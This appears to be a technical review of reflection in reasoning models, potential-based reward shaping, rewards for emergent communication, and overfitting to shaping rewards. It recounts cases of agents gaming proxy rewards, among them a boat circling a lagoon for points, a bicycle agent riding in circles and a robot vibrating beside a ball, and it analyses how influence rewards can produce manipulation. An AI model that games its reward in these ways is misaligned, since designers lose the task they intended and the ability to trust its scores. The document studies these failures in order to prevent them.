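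Countdown is also an unusually good task for checking, because the first combination is usually wrong and the model can see that the result doesn't equal the target. With illustrative values of p = 0.1, c = 0.6 and d = 0, the formula gives a gain of 54 points. In competition mathematics, a wrong answer often looks as plausible as a right one. With illustrative values of p = 0.8, c = 0.2 and d = 0.01, the gain is only 3.2 points. Researchers who claim that reflection is useful should therefore report how often the first attempt fails and how easily the model can recognise a failure.

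### Penalising reflection and length

Developers want shorter chains of thought because tokens cost money and take time, and several groups have trained models to reflect less. Their work provides useful removal experiments, although most of these experiments change several things at once.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, reduced the reward for a correct answer if the response was long or contained many words like "wait" and "alternatively". Responses from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters became 53.1% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. In the smaller model, penalising only the reflection words raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while penalising only length raised it by 1.4.

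Harm from reflection is only one possible explanation for this result. The extra training itself could account for part of the gain, because the main comparisons don't include a model that received the same extra training with a reward for accuracy alone. The token limit could also have contributed. Yu and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and the smaller model's responses on the AIME averaged more than 12,000 before training, so many attempts were probably cut off. Shorter responses are more likely to finish within the limit.

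*REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both explanations, using a similar model with 7 billion parameters. Further practice, through training on accuracy alone, raised the model's score by less than a point, from 80.4% to 81.2%. Halving the token limit from 16,000 to 8,000 lowered the original model's score from 80.4% to 75.1%, so the limit can matter a lot.

In their experiments, a reward for short responses cut response length to 57% of the original, but it also lowered accuracy to 76.9%, 4.3 points below the result of training on accuracy alone. The loss was concentrated on the three easier test sets. For example, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.0% on grade-school word problems and from 82.3% to 72.2% on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. On the word problems, reflection words dropped from about one in 98 tokens to one in 814. On the AIME, the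 model kept most of its reflection words and its accuracy barely changed.

Deng and colleagues then added a penalty for responses with unusually few reflection words. Accuracy rose to 82.1%, with responses at 72% of the original length. But they also stopped rewarding short wrong answers in the same comparison, so the recovery may not be due to reflection alone.

Their most informative test simulates removal. They used a larger model to find where the right answer first appeared in each transcript, cut everything after that point and had the original model finish. Accuracy was 80.6%, no worse than before, using 76% of the tokens. Cutting every transcript after 80% of its thinking saved the same number of tokens but lowered accuracy to 74.5%. Accuracy therefore depends on where the cut is made as well as how much it removes.

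This doesn't contradict the 3.8-point loss that Kang and colleagues found when they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. The larger model looked for the first *right* answer, so it contributed some of its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues stopped at the first answer whether or not it was right, so Qwen3-8B couldn't correct the wrong ones.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), Liu, Zhou and colleagues rewarded correct answers that stayed under a target length, which was longer for harder questions. The reward did not measure reflection. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average response length on the 2024 AIME fell from 15,956 to 5,263 tokens. Backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% of the reasoning behaviours counted, while verification's share stayed about the same. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.5%.

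Liu and colleagues got much worse results with a cruder method. When they treated every response over 4,096 tokens as wrong during training, accuracy on the AIME dropped to 19.2%. Together, these results suggest that models can lose much of their repetition with little or no loss of accuracy, but pushing for shorter responses eventually removes the working that produces the answer. Deng and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall once responses were shorter than about 70% of their original length.

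### The confound of difficulty

Yu and colleagues also justify their penalty by observing that, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, wrong responses contained more reflection words than right ones, and accuracy fell as the number of these words rose. They conclude that too much reflection traps a model in unproductive and often incorrect reasoning.

Their own data suggest a simpler explanation. Models used more reflection words on harder sets of problems, and models get harder problems wrong more often anyway. As the previous section described, mixing easy and hard questions in this way can hide the benefit of checking, and invented numbers show how large the effect can be.

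| | Few reflection words | Many reflection words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 attempts, 80% correct | 10 attempts, 90% correct |
| Hard questions | 10 attempts, 10% correct | 90 attempts, 20% correct |
| All questions | 100 attempts, 73% correct | 100 attempts, 27% correct |

In each row of questions, attempts with many reflection words are 10 percentage points more accurate than attempts with few. Over all questions, they are 46 points less accurate, because most of them are on hard questions.

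A model that starts badly has more to correct, so it may write "wait" more often, even among several attempts at the same question. Only changing the amount of reflection can therefore show whether reflection causes errors or is a symptom of them. When Kang and colleagues cut off everything after the first answer, accuracy fell on all five test sets, by 3.0 to 5.8 points. If reflection after the first answer mainly caused errors, accuracy should have risen.

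Unhelpful reflection may still occur earlier in the transcript, where Yu and colleagues' penalty also applies. Reflection increases with difficulty when counted by words but decreases when counted by repeated answers. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times on average on the easiest set and 3.7 times on the 2025 AIME. A team that reports "less reflection" needs to say which measure it reduced.

### Running an intervention

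The experiments above suggest a procedure that works for other emergent properties too.

| Step | In reasoning models | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the property | Stop the model at its first answer | How much the finished system relies on the property |
| Add it to a system that lacks it | Prime Llama with examples of backtracking | Whether the property can produce the gain |
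| Add a look-alike | Prime with filler of the same length, or with text that restates one solution | Whether some side effect of the change produces the gain |
| Match the cost | Give each training set the same number of tokens, or cut the same number of tokens at an arbitrary place | Whether the gain comes from the property or from extra resources |
| Separate training from use | Compare first and final answers for models trained with and without reflection | Whether the property helps the system learn, helps it perform, or both |

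The look-alike should share everything with the real property except the feature that is supposed to matter. For backtracking, that means the same length, vocabulary, format and kind of arithmetic, but no abandoned attempts. No single look-alike can rule out every other explanation, so it is better to use several that each differ from the property in one way. The wrong-answer examples did this well because they made the solutions wrong but kept the behaviours.

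Researchers matching the size of training sets have to choose between equal tokens and equal questions. Kang and colleagues matched tokens, so their more reflective sets had fewer questions. Matching questions would have given those sets more text. A team with the resources should run both comparisons. If the property helps in only one, its benefit depends on whether tokens or questions are scarcer.

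To separate a property's effect during training from its effect during use, a team needs to train systems with and without the property, then test each with the property available and blocked. For agents with a message channel, this means blocking the channel throughout training for half of the groups, then testing every group with the channel open and blocked. Suppose the groups trained with messages finish 70% of their jobs with the channel open and 66% with it blocked, and the groups trained without messages finish 40% either way. Messaging then adds 26 percentage points through learning and 4 through use. A team that only blocked the channel in finished systems would find the 4-point difference and might dismiss messaging as useless. If the team instead compared the two kinds of groups only with the channel open, it would find a 30-point difference and might conclude that the agents rely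 on messages to coordinate.

Each condition also needs several runs from different random starting points. In the image experiments, Ma and colleagues found that the share of responses with reflection words rose and fell with response length, while accuracy sometimes improved as responses got shorter. A single run could easily have suggested that reflection had caused the improvement, or that it had hindered it.

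### Small models and mathematical tasks

Most of the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues used models of 3 billion for their priming experiments, and Kang and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion for their truncation experiments. The results for larger models give some reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues trained models to be brief, their 32-billion-parameter model lost about one point of accuracy, while their smaller models gained. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model that Kang and colleagues measured, gained only 1.5 points from reflection, but its first answers were already right 89.1% of the time.

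Many of the smaller models also learned to reflect by imitating transcripts from a larger one, so reflection isn't strictly emergent in them. Penalising a copied habit may have different effects from penalising one that developed because it earned rewards.

Almost all the tasks were mathematical problems with a single answer that a program can check. Yu and colleagues also tried MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 41% less and scored 0.7 points higher. The model gets no feedback on its mistakes while working on either kind of task. A coding agent does get feedback when it runs its program and sees it crash, much as a Countdown player does on missing the target, so reflection may well help more in coding than in competition mathematics, where it adds a few points.

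## Reward the property without changing which behaviour is best

If an intervention shows that a property helps, the obvious next step is to reward it so that the system develops it sooner. The system then optimises the sum of a task reward, given only for success, and a shaping reward, given for intermediate behaviour. The behaviour that maximises this sum may not solve the task. In 1999, three researchers proved that one form of shaping reward never changes which behaviour is best. Most rewards that researchers have tried for emergent properties don't have that form.

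### Why a task reward is often not enough

A system that earns reward only for success learns nothing until it first succeeds by luck. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves left or right at random. It walks straight to a goal five steps away once in 32 attempts, and to a goal 20 steps away about once in a million. Indirect walks also reach the goal, but they give little indication of which steps helped. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of an agent told to make a cup of coffee. The agent gets no reward unless it has already turned on the coffee maker, which may itself be hard to learn. A bonus for turning on the machine would let the agent start learning much earlier.

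### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. To help it, they rewarded progress towards the goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the agent rode in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without reaching the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

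A small example shows why circling can pay. An agent stands five steps from a goal worth 10. It also gets +1 for each step that takes it closer and loses nothing for stepping away. The discount factor is 0.99. If it walks straight to the goal, it earns

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 0.99⁴ × 10 = 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51.

If it steps forward and back forever, it earns 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.25.

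Looping earns more than three times as much reward as reaching the goal, so an agent that learns well will loop. A better training algorithm would only help it find the loop sooner.

The usual remedy is to lower the bonus. Below about 0.2 per step, walking to the goal becomes the best choice again, but that threshold depends on the whole set-up and drops to about 0.02 with a discount factor of 0.999. Forbes and colleagues note that lowering the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears may also remove much of the bonus's benefit, and generally doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

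### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that needs no such tuning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any rough estimate of how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back usually costs about as much. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

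[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. This cancellation, called telescoping, leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change this value because it depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the policy that was best before is still best.

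If the potential in the example is minus the distance to the goal, it starts at −5 and reaches 0 at the goal. The first step forward now gives a reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives −0.95.

| | Task reward only | With +1 per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |

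Both routes earn exactly 5 in shaping reward, which is −Φ(s₀), so the route to the goal earns 9.61 more than the loop, as it would without any bonus. Each round trip of the loop yields about 0.1 in shaping reward, and over an endless run these gains add up to 5. Bahrpeyma corrects the common claim that a cycle earns nothing under this scheme. The scheme guarantees that no route earns more shaping reward than another.

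Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus may change the best behaviour in some environment, unless one makes further assumptions about that environment. A different bonus can still be harmless in a particular case, as a bonus of 0.1 per step is in the corridor. But a team that uses one has to show this for its own task, and again whenever the task changes.

### What the theorem leaves open

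The theorem concerns which behaviour is best, not how soon an agent finds it. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potentials work like first guesses that experience corrects.

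The theorem holds for any potential, including a bad one. If the potential in the corridor were plus the distance to the goal, the first step towards the goal would be penalised by 1.04. Going to the goal would still be the best choice in the long run, but an agent with a limited training budget might never learn this.

Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on a 25-by-25 grid. They set each state's potential to the highest total reward an agent can earn from there. Every best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent should easily tell them apart. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned the route quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. If the initial Q-values are too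 high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise a good one, and if they are too low, it tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end the episode.

Episodes that end cause a different problem, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has no time to shrink. In the opening example, a bonus of 0.05 per message made chatting earn more reward than working. The team might try to make this bonus safe by setting the potential to 0.05 times the number of messages so far. Ignoring discounting, an agent that sends 40 messages still gains an extra 2, the potential it finishes with, just as it did under the old bonus. The potential has to be 0 in the final state, so that the last step takes the 2 away. Müller and Kudenko stress that this also applies when the training program cuts an episode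 off after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to overlook.

### Bonuses that depend on what came before

Many useful bonuses are not based on a fixed score for each state. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. A curiosity bonus rewards it for situations that a prediction network, still learning itself, gets wrong. Such bonuses can go badly wrong. In an experiment that Forbes and colleagues recount, an agent rewarded for unpredictable sights became "addicted" to a screen showing random images.

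Forbes and colleagues proved that potentials can depend on any variables, including the agent's whole history, without changing which behaviour is best, as long as they meet a condition at the end of the episode. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, converts an existing bonus to this form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of an episode with N steps. The potential is −U_t at every step before the end and −U₀/γᴺ at the end. F then equals the original bonus on every step but the last, where it is the original bonus minus U₀/γᴺ⁻¹. This subtracts the episode's total discounted bonus, scaled up to offset the discounting of the last step. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 1 and 0 over three steps, U₀ is 1.9. The converted bonus on the last step is −1.9 / 0.81, or about −2.35, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 2.35, which is 0 apart from rounding.

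A large penalty at the end of an episode is hard to learn from, because the agent can't easily tell which earlier actions caused it. A more general version, generalized reward matching, spreads the penalty over the episode, for instance by subtracting each bonus one step after giving it. In two small grid worlds, Forbes and colleagues found that both methods stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

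The guarantee requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later. Most rewards for *empowerment*, meaning an agent's control over its own future states, violate this condition. Taking the bonus back later can also undo its benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a long video game in which rewards are rare, Bahrpeyma reports that corrections like these did no better than exploration without any shaping. A later method from the same group kept the benefit in that game. It uses the agent's estimates to adjust each bonus just enough that an action with a lower task reward never looks like the better one.

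A simpler repair is to shrink the bonus gradually to zero, so that the last part of training uses only the task reward. Mirchandani and colleagues instead give a bonus for each useful subtask at most once per episode, so that the agent can't gain by repeating it, and subtract all the bonuses if the agent completes the whole task. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so this is safe only if the bonuses are worth less in total than success.

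### Several agents at once

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best behaviour to preserve. The equivalent is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Bahrpeyma and Forbes et al. both credit Devlin and Kudenko with proving that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. As before, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping adds the same amount to an agent's total reward whichever policy it chooses, so a change of policy benefits the agent if and only if it would have done so without the bonus.

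This guarantee also applies to bad equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, everyone cooperating and everyone going alone are both equilibria. Shaping cannot remove either, though it can affect which one the agents settle into.

Communication has a bad equilibrium too. If a speaker sends random symbols, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to send anything else. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that agents often fail to use a message channel at all. Making the speaker slightly informative may not help, because a listener with one clearly best action without messages should still ignore messages that are nearly random. Algorithms that reward randomness to encourage exploration push the speaker further towards noise. Researchers have therefore tried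 to reward communication directly.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. Agent k receives

r = α · e + β · c, with c = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

Here e is the task reward, and α and β are weights. The influence reward c compares two sets of probabilities for the next action aⱼ of another agent j in its state sⱼ. The first set takes into account what agent k did. The second is an average over the actions agent k could have taken, much like the average over messages in Lowe and colleagues' causal influence of communication. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are the same and grows as they differ. If agent j goes left 50% of the time on average over agent k's possible actions, but 90% of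 the time after agent k's actual action, the reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river. In Harvest, agents can ruin the supply by picking too fast. Each agent earns most in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, so the group's total reward shows how well its members cooperate. The researchers compared agents that had the influence reward with standard agents, and with agents that could see the others' actions but got no reward for influence. They ran each design with five random seeds.

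Agents with the influence reward earned a significantly higher group total in both games, and in Harvest the agents without it hardly learned at all. One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple. Its movements showed the other agents whether there were apples they couldn't see, although it had no message channel.

In another experiment, agents had a communication channel, and the influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose messages. The part that chose actions learned from the task reward alone. These agents learned faster than agents whose messages were also trained on the task reward, and scored higher for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the message-choosing part received no task reward. Influence was rare, exceeding its average on fewer than 10% of time steps.

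The influence reward doesn't have the potential-based form, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Jaques and colleagues admit that an agent may be able to influence another uncooperatively. They argue that this can't happen through messages, because a listener that learns only from the task reward will change its action only if the message helps it. As evidence, they report that agents that were influenced more received more reward themselves, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest over 100 combinations of settings and starting points.

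The correlation is weak support because a run that trained well could have both more influence and more reward. The argument also misses the case where two actions are equally good for the listener. The listener then loses nothing by letting the message decide between them, so the speaker collects its influence reward and nobody is better off. The group's total is the reliable evidence, because the influence reward didn't feed into it directly. It still calls for some caution, since the reported scores come from the best settings and influence agents have more settings to adjust, including the two weights and how quickly the influence reward is introduced.

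In a last experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to calculate its own influence reward, so it no longer needed access to their networks. These agents also beat the standard agents. Jaques and colleagues report higher group totals than the previous best for the two games, 275 and 750, which came from a method that let agents see one another's rewards.

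They increased the weight of the influence reward during training instead of fading it out, so an agent trained this way ends up optimising the mixture of rewards. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents earn the influence reward for affecting others, whether or not anyone benefits. In its proposed framework, each agent tries to maximise control over its own future, and whether behaviour is helpful or selfish depends on whose control is maximised.

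### Rewarding signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues aimed only to get agents to start using the channel. They turned Lowe and colleagues' two conditions, positive signalling and positive listening, into *losses*, quantities that training reduces.

The signalling loss encourages a speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall, but only a few of them in any one situation:

L_signal = −E[ λ · H(average message policy) − (H(message | situation) − H_target)² ].

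H is entropy and λ is a weight. The target entropy for a single situation is usually half the maximum. With 20 symbols, that is about as uncertain as an even choice among four or five. Eccles and colleagues found that pushing the uncertainty in each situation down to zero led to poor solutions. They suspect the training signal becomes unstable as the speaker nears certainty.

For the listener, the training program runs the listener's network a second time with the messages replaced by zeros, and trains this second output to predict what the listener does when it sees the messages. The loss rewards the listener for departing from that prediction. If the listener goes left 90% of the time given its messages, and the prediction without them is 50%, the probabilities differ by 0.4 for "left" and 0.4 for "right", so the listener is credited with 0.8.

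Eccles and colleagues state that most policies which do well on these losses earn little task reward. Much of what a speaker knows is useless to the listener, and most ways of reacting to messages do harm, especially before the speaker has a sensible code. The losses are meant to give each agent something to learn from while the other is still behaving randomly. After that, the task reward has to lead them to a useful code.

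They tested this on a task in which a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, the listener names the sum, and both get a reward of 1 if the sum is right. A listener that ignores the symbols is right at most about 10% of the time, because it has to guess the speaker's digit. At intervals during training, the researchers calculated how much the best possible listener could gain from the current speaker's messages, and how much the best possible speaker could gain from the current listener. If the speaker's symbols are random, the listener's gain is zero. If they only separate the digits below 5 from the rest, the listener can reach 20%, so using the symbols increases its reward.

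The other task was Treasure Hunt, a grid search that Eccles and colleagues designed to limit the score agents could reach without communicating. They report that the losses made communication easier to learn in the digit task, and that in Treasure Hunt the agents communicated more consistently and scored better. An improvement past that limit can't come from better searching alone, so it is stronger evidence than a rise in signalling would be.

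### More influence is not always better communication

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, object that both methods assume more influence means better communication, an assumption that can fail when agents compete. In their game, the sender sees a target on a circle. The receiver has its own target, a fixed number of degrees away, which it can't see. The receiver reads the sender's message and picks a point on the circle, and each agent's loss is the number of degrees between that point and its own target. When the targets are 0° apart, the agents want the same thing, and when they are 180° apart, one's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the message is useless, each agent loses 90 on average.

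When the messages were symbols from a fixed list, the agents communicated more the closer their targets were, and hardly at all once the targets were 120° apart. When the messages were continuous numbers, much more information got through. But with gaps of 120° and 150°, the receiver found its target almost perfectly while the sender lost about 120 and 150 points respectively, more than the 90 it would have lost without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and reserve "communication" for cases where both agents benefit.

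Neither a reward for influence nor the agents' total loss distinguishes these. With a gap of 120°, the losses are 0 and 120 if the receiver takes everything and 60 and 60 under a fair compromise, so the total is 120 either way. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest adding up the squared losses, which gives 14,400 for the first outcome and 7,200 for the second. They present this as a rule of thumb for choosing settings and still recommend checking that each agent does better than it would without messages.

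Their result also shows a limit of the argument that a listener can't be misled because it can ignore messages. In the circle game, it is the sender who loses. An influence reward would reinforce messages that work against the sender's interests, and with a large enough weight, sending them would become the sender's best policy.

Sometimes it is better to change the game than to add a reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues also studied a negotiation in which two agents split a set of items, and found that the agent with the advantage hid its proposals because it did better without communicating. When they changed the rule for ending the negotiation so that both agents did badly without communication, the agents learned to communicate without any added reward for it.

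### Reflection in language models

The same theory applies to a reasoning model. Suppose a team gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for every check in the chain of thought. A wrong answer with 12 checks then scores 1.2, while a right answer with one check scores 1.1. To keep the bonus from changing which behaviour is best, the team sets the potential to 0.1 times the number of checks so far, and to 0 at the end.

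Suppose the training method credits each token with the total reward that follows it, as REINFORCE does. With no discounting, the bonuses that follow any point in the response add up to minus the potential at that point, which depends on what the model has already written and not on the token it writes next. On average, then, the bonus can't make checking look better than not checking, although it may make training more or less noisy. Potential-based shaping can guide an algorithm that learns by updating its estimates one step at a time, but it gives no guidance here.

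A bonus or penalty that changes how often such a model checks its work therefore also changes what the model is optimising. Deng and colleagues' penalty on responses with few reflection words is an example. A team can use this kind of reward if it fades it out before training ends. It can also leave the reward alone and change the model's initial tendencies, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they primed Llama with examples of backtracking.

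## Find out whether a system has overfitted to the shaping reward

A shaping reward can fail in two ways. In *exploitation*, the trained system collects the extra reward without getting better at the task. In *over-tuning*, the designer adjusts the reward until training works with one algorithm and one group of settings, but training then fails with others. Because the reward itself encourages exploitation, a better learning algorithm usually makes it worse. Over-tuning comes from how the designer chose the reward, and it can happen even when the reward describes the task correctly.

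### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

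The game's points worked like a shaping reward, although nobody had added them as one. Like the progress reward for the bicycle that rode in circles, they rewarded something that usually goes along with doing the task well. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark of learning algorithms, where this agent would have counted as a success. Also measuring the share of races finished would have revealed the failure.

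### A reward that works for one algorithm

Over-tuning is harder to see, because the system succeeds at the task in the designer's set-up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. They used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty to test how well such rewards carry over to other set-ups.

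The world is a grid of 6 by 6 or 4 by 4 squares with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

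A reward function here consists of four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The plain task reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values between −1 and 1 for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, which learns the Q-values described earlier. Then they repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

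For a second comparison, they trained agents on each of 107 reward functions that human designers had written, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Training lasted 5,000 episodes, again with ten agents each.

In both experiments, they ranked the reward functions by task score under each set-up and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of reward function pairs that two set-ups rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

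| The two set-ups | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
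| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two set-ups rank two reward functions in the same order about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even PPO and A2C, the most similar pair, do so only about 63% of the time.

Some rewards worked in one set-up and failed in another. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent about 94,300 steps without hunger over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 12,600 when it was 0.99. One plausible reason is that a penalty of 1 per step adds up to about 87 over an episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 5 at 0.8, so the learner's estimates have to change much more at 0.99.

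The best reward function also differed between every pair of hyperparameter settings. In 16 of 18 follow-up comparisons, each with 1,000 new runs per reward, the best reward for a setting significantly beat the top rewards taken from other settings. The best reward differed between algorithms in five of the six pairs. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the plain task reward, so shaping did not help them.

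These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Task scores vary from run to run, so averages over ten runs would not produce identical rankings even with the same set-up. Booth and colleagues don't report how well a set-up agrees with itself on fresh runs, so we don't know how high τ could go. Luck can also inflate extreme results. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN averaged 232,055 over ten runs and A2C only 107, the largest gap they found. When they retested this reward with 30 new runs, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but it shrank by almost half.

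Over-tuning also makes comparisons between systems less reliable. Suppose a team tunes a shaping reward for agents with a message channel, then removes the channel, retrains with the same reward, and sees fewer finished jobs. The channel may have helped, or the reward may suit agents with a channel better. If the reward is the reason, the agents without a channel needed a reward tuned for them. Booth and colleagues give the same warning about tests that remove part of a learning algorithm.

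### Thirty designers and a simple grid

To see whether this happens in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. The participants, from four American research universities, were 18 doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here includes people who had only passed a thorough course. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could watch a graph of the task score as the agent trained. The first 12 used the larger grid, but they struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

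The researchers then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best behaviour under the plain task reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) described a different task from the one the participants intended.

One of these rewards was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. It gives the best state the highest reward, but a rough calculation shows that when the food is far from the water, the agent does better to stay by the water, hungry. On the smaller grid, the food can be 3 or 9 steps from the water, and thirst returns after about ten steps on average. With the food 3 steps away, a trip from the water gives about 7 steps of eating, each worth 0.5 more than standing by the water, and about 3 thirsty steps back, each worth 0.55 less. The trip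 gains about 3.6 and loses about 1.5. With the food 9 steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives, so it eats for about 4 steps on average and walks back thirsty for about 6. This trip gains about 1.9 and loses about 3.4.

This is exploitation, and it follows from how the participants thought about rewards. Most (83%) ranked the states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that an agent adds rewards up over time, so a modest reward it can collect at every step may add up to more than a large one that takes effort to reach.

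In a separate test, Booth and colleagues counted a participant as having overfitted if another reward the person had tried beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 under DDQN, PPO or A2C with standard settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) met this definition. One participant tried a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that averaged 1,031.

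The 68% figure depends heavily on how overfitting is defined. A difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is 4 steps out of 200 in each episode. Participants had tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and another reward only had to beat the submitted one with any of three algorithms, so noise alone could explain some cases. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen. It shows that many people discarded rewards that would have carried over better, but not that their own agents did badly. The evidence about participants' habits is clearer, since 97% shaped the reward even though all the algorithms on offer could learn from the plain task reward.

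All of this comes from a single small grid world with an agreed task score. Real tasks often lack such a score, which makes over-tuning harder to detect, and there is no obvious reason why it should be rarer in those tasks.

### Why harder optimisation widens the gap

Exploitation and over-tuning share a statistical cause. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever errors raise that score. Write the proxy score S as the true value V plus an error E. If V and E are independent and normally distributed around 0, then

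expected V, given S = s · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

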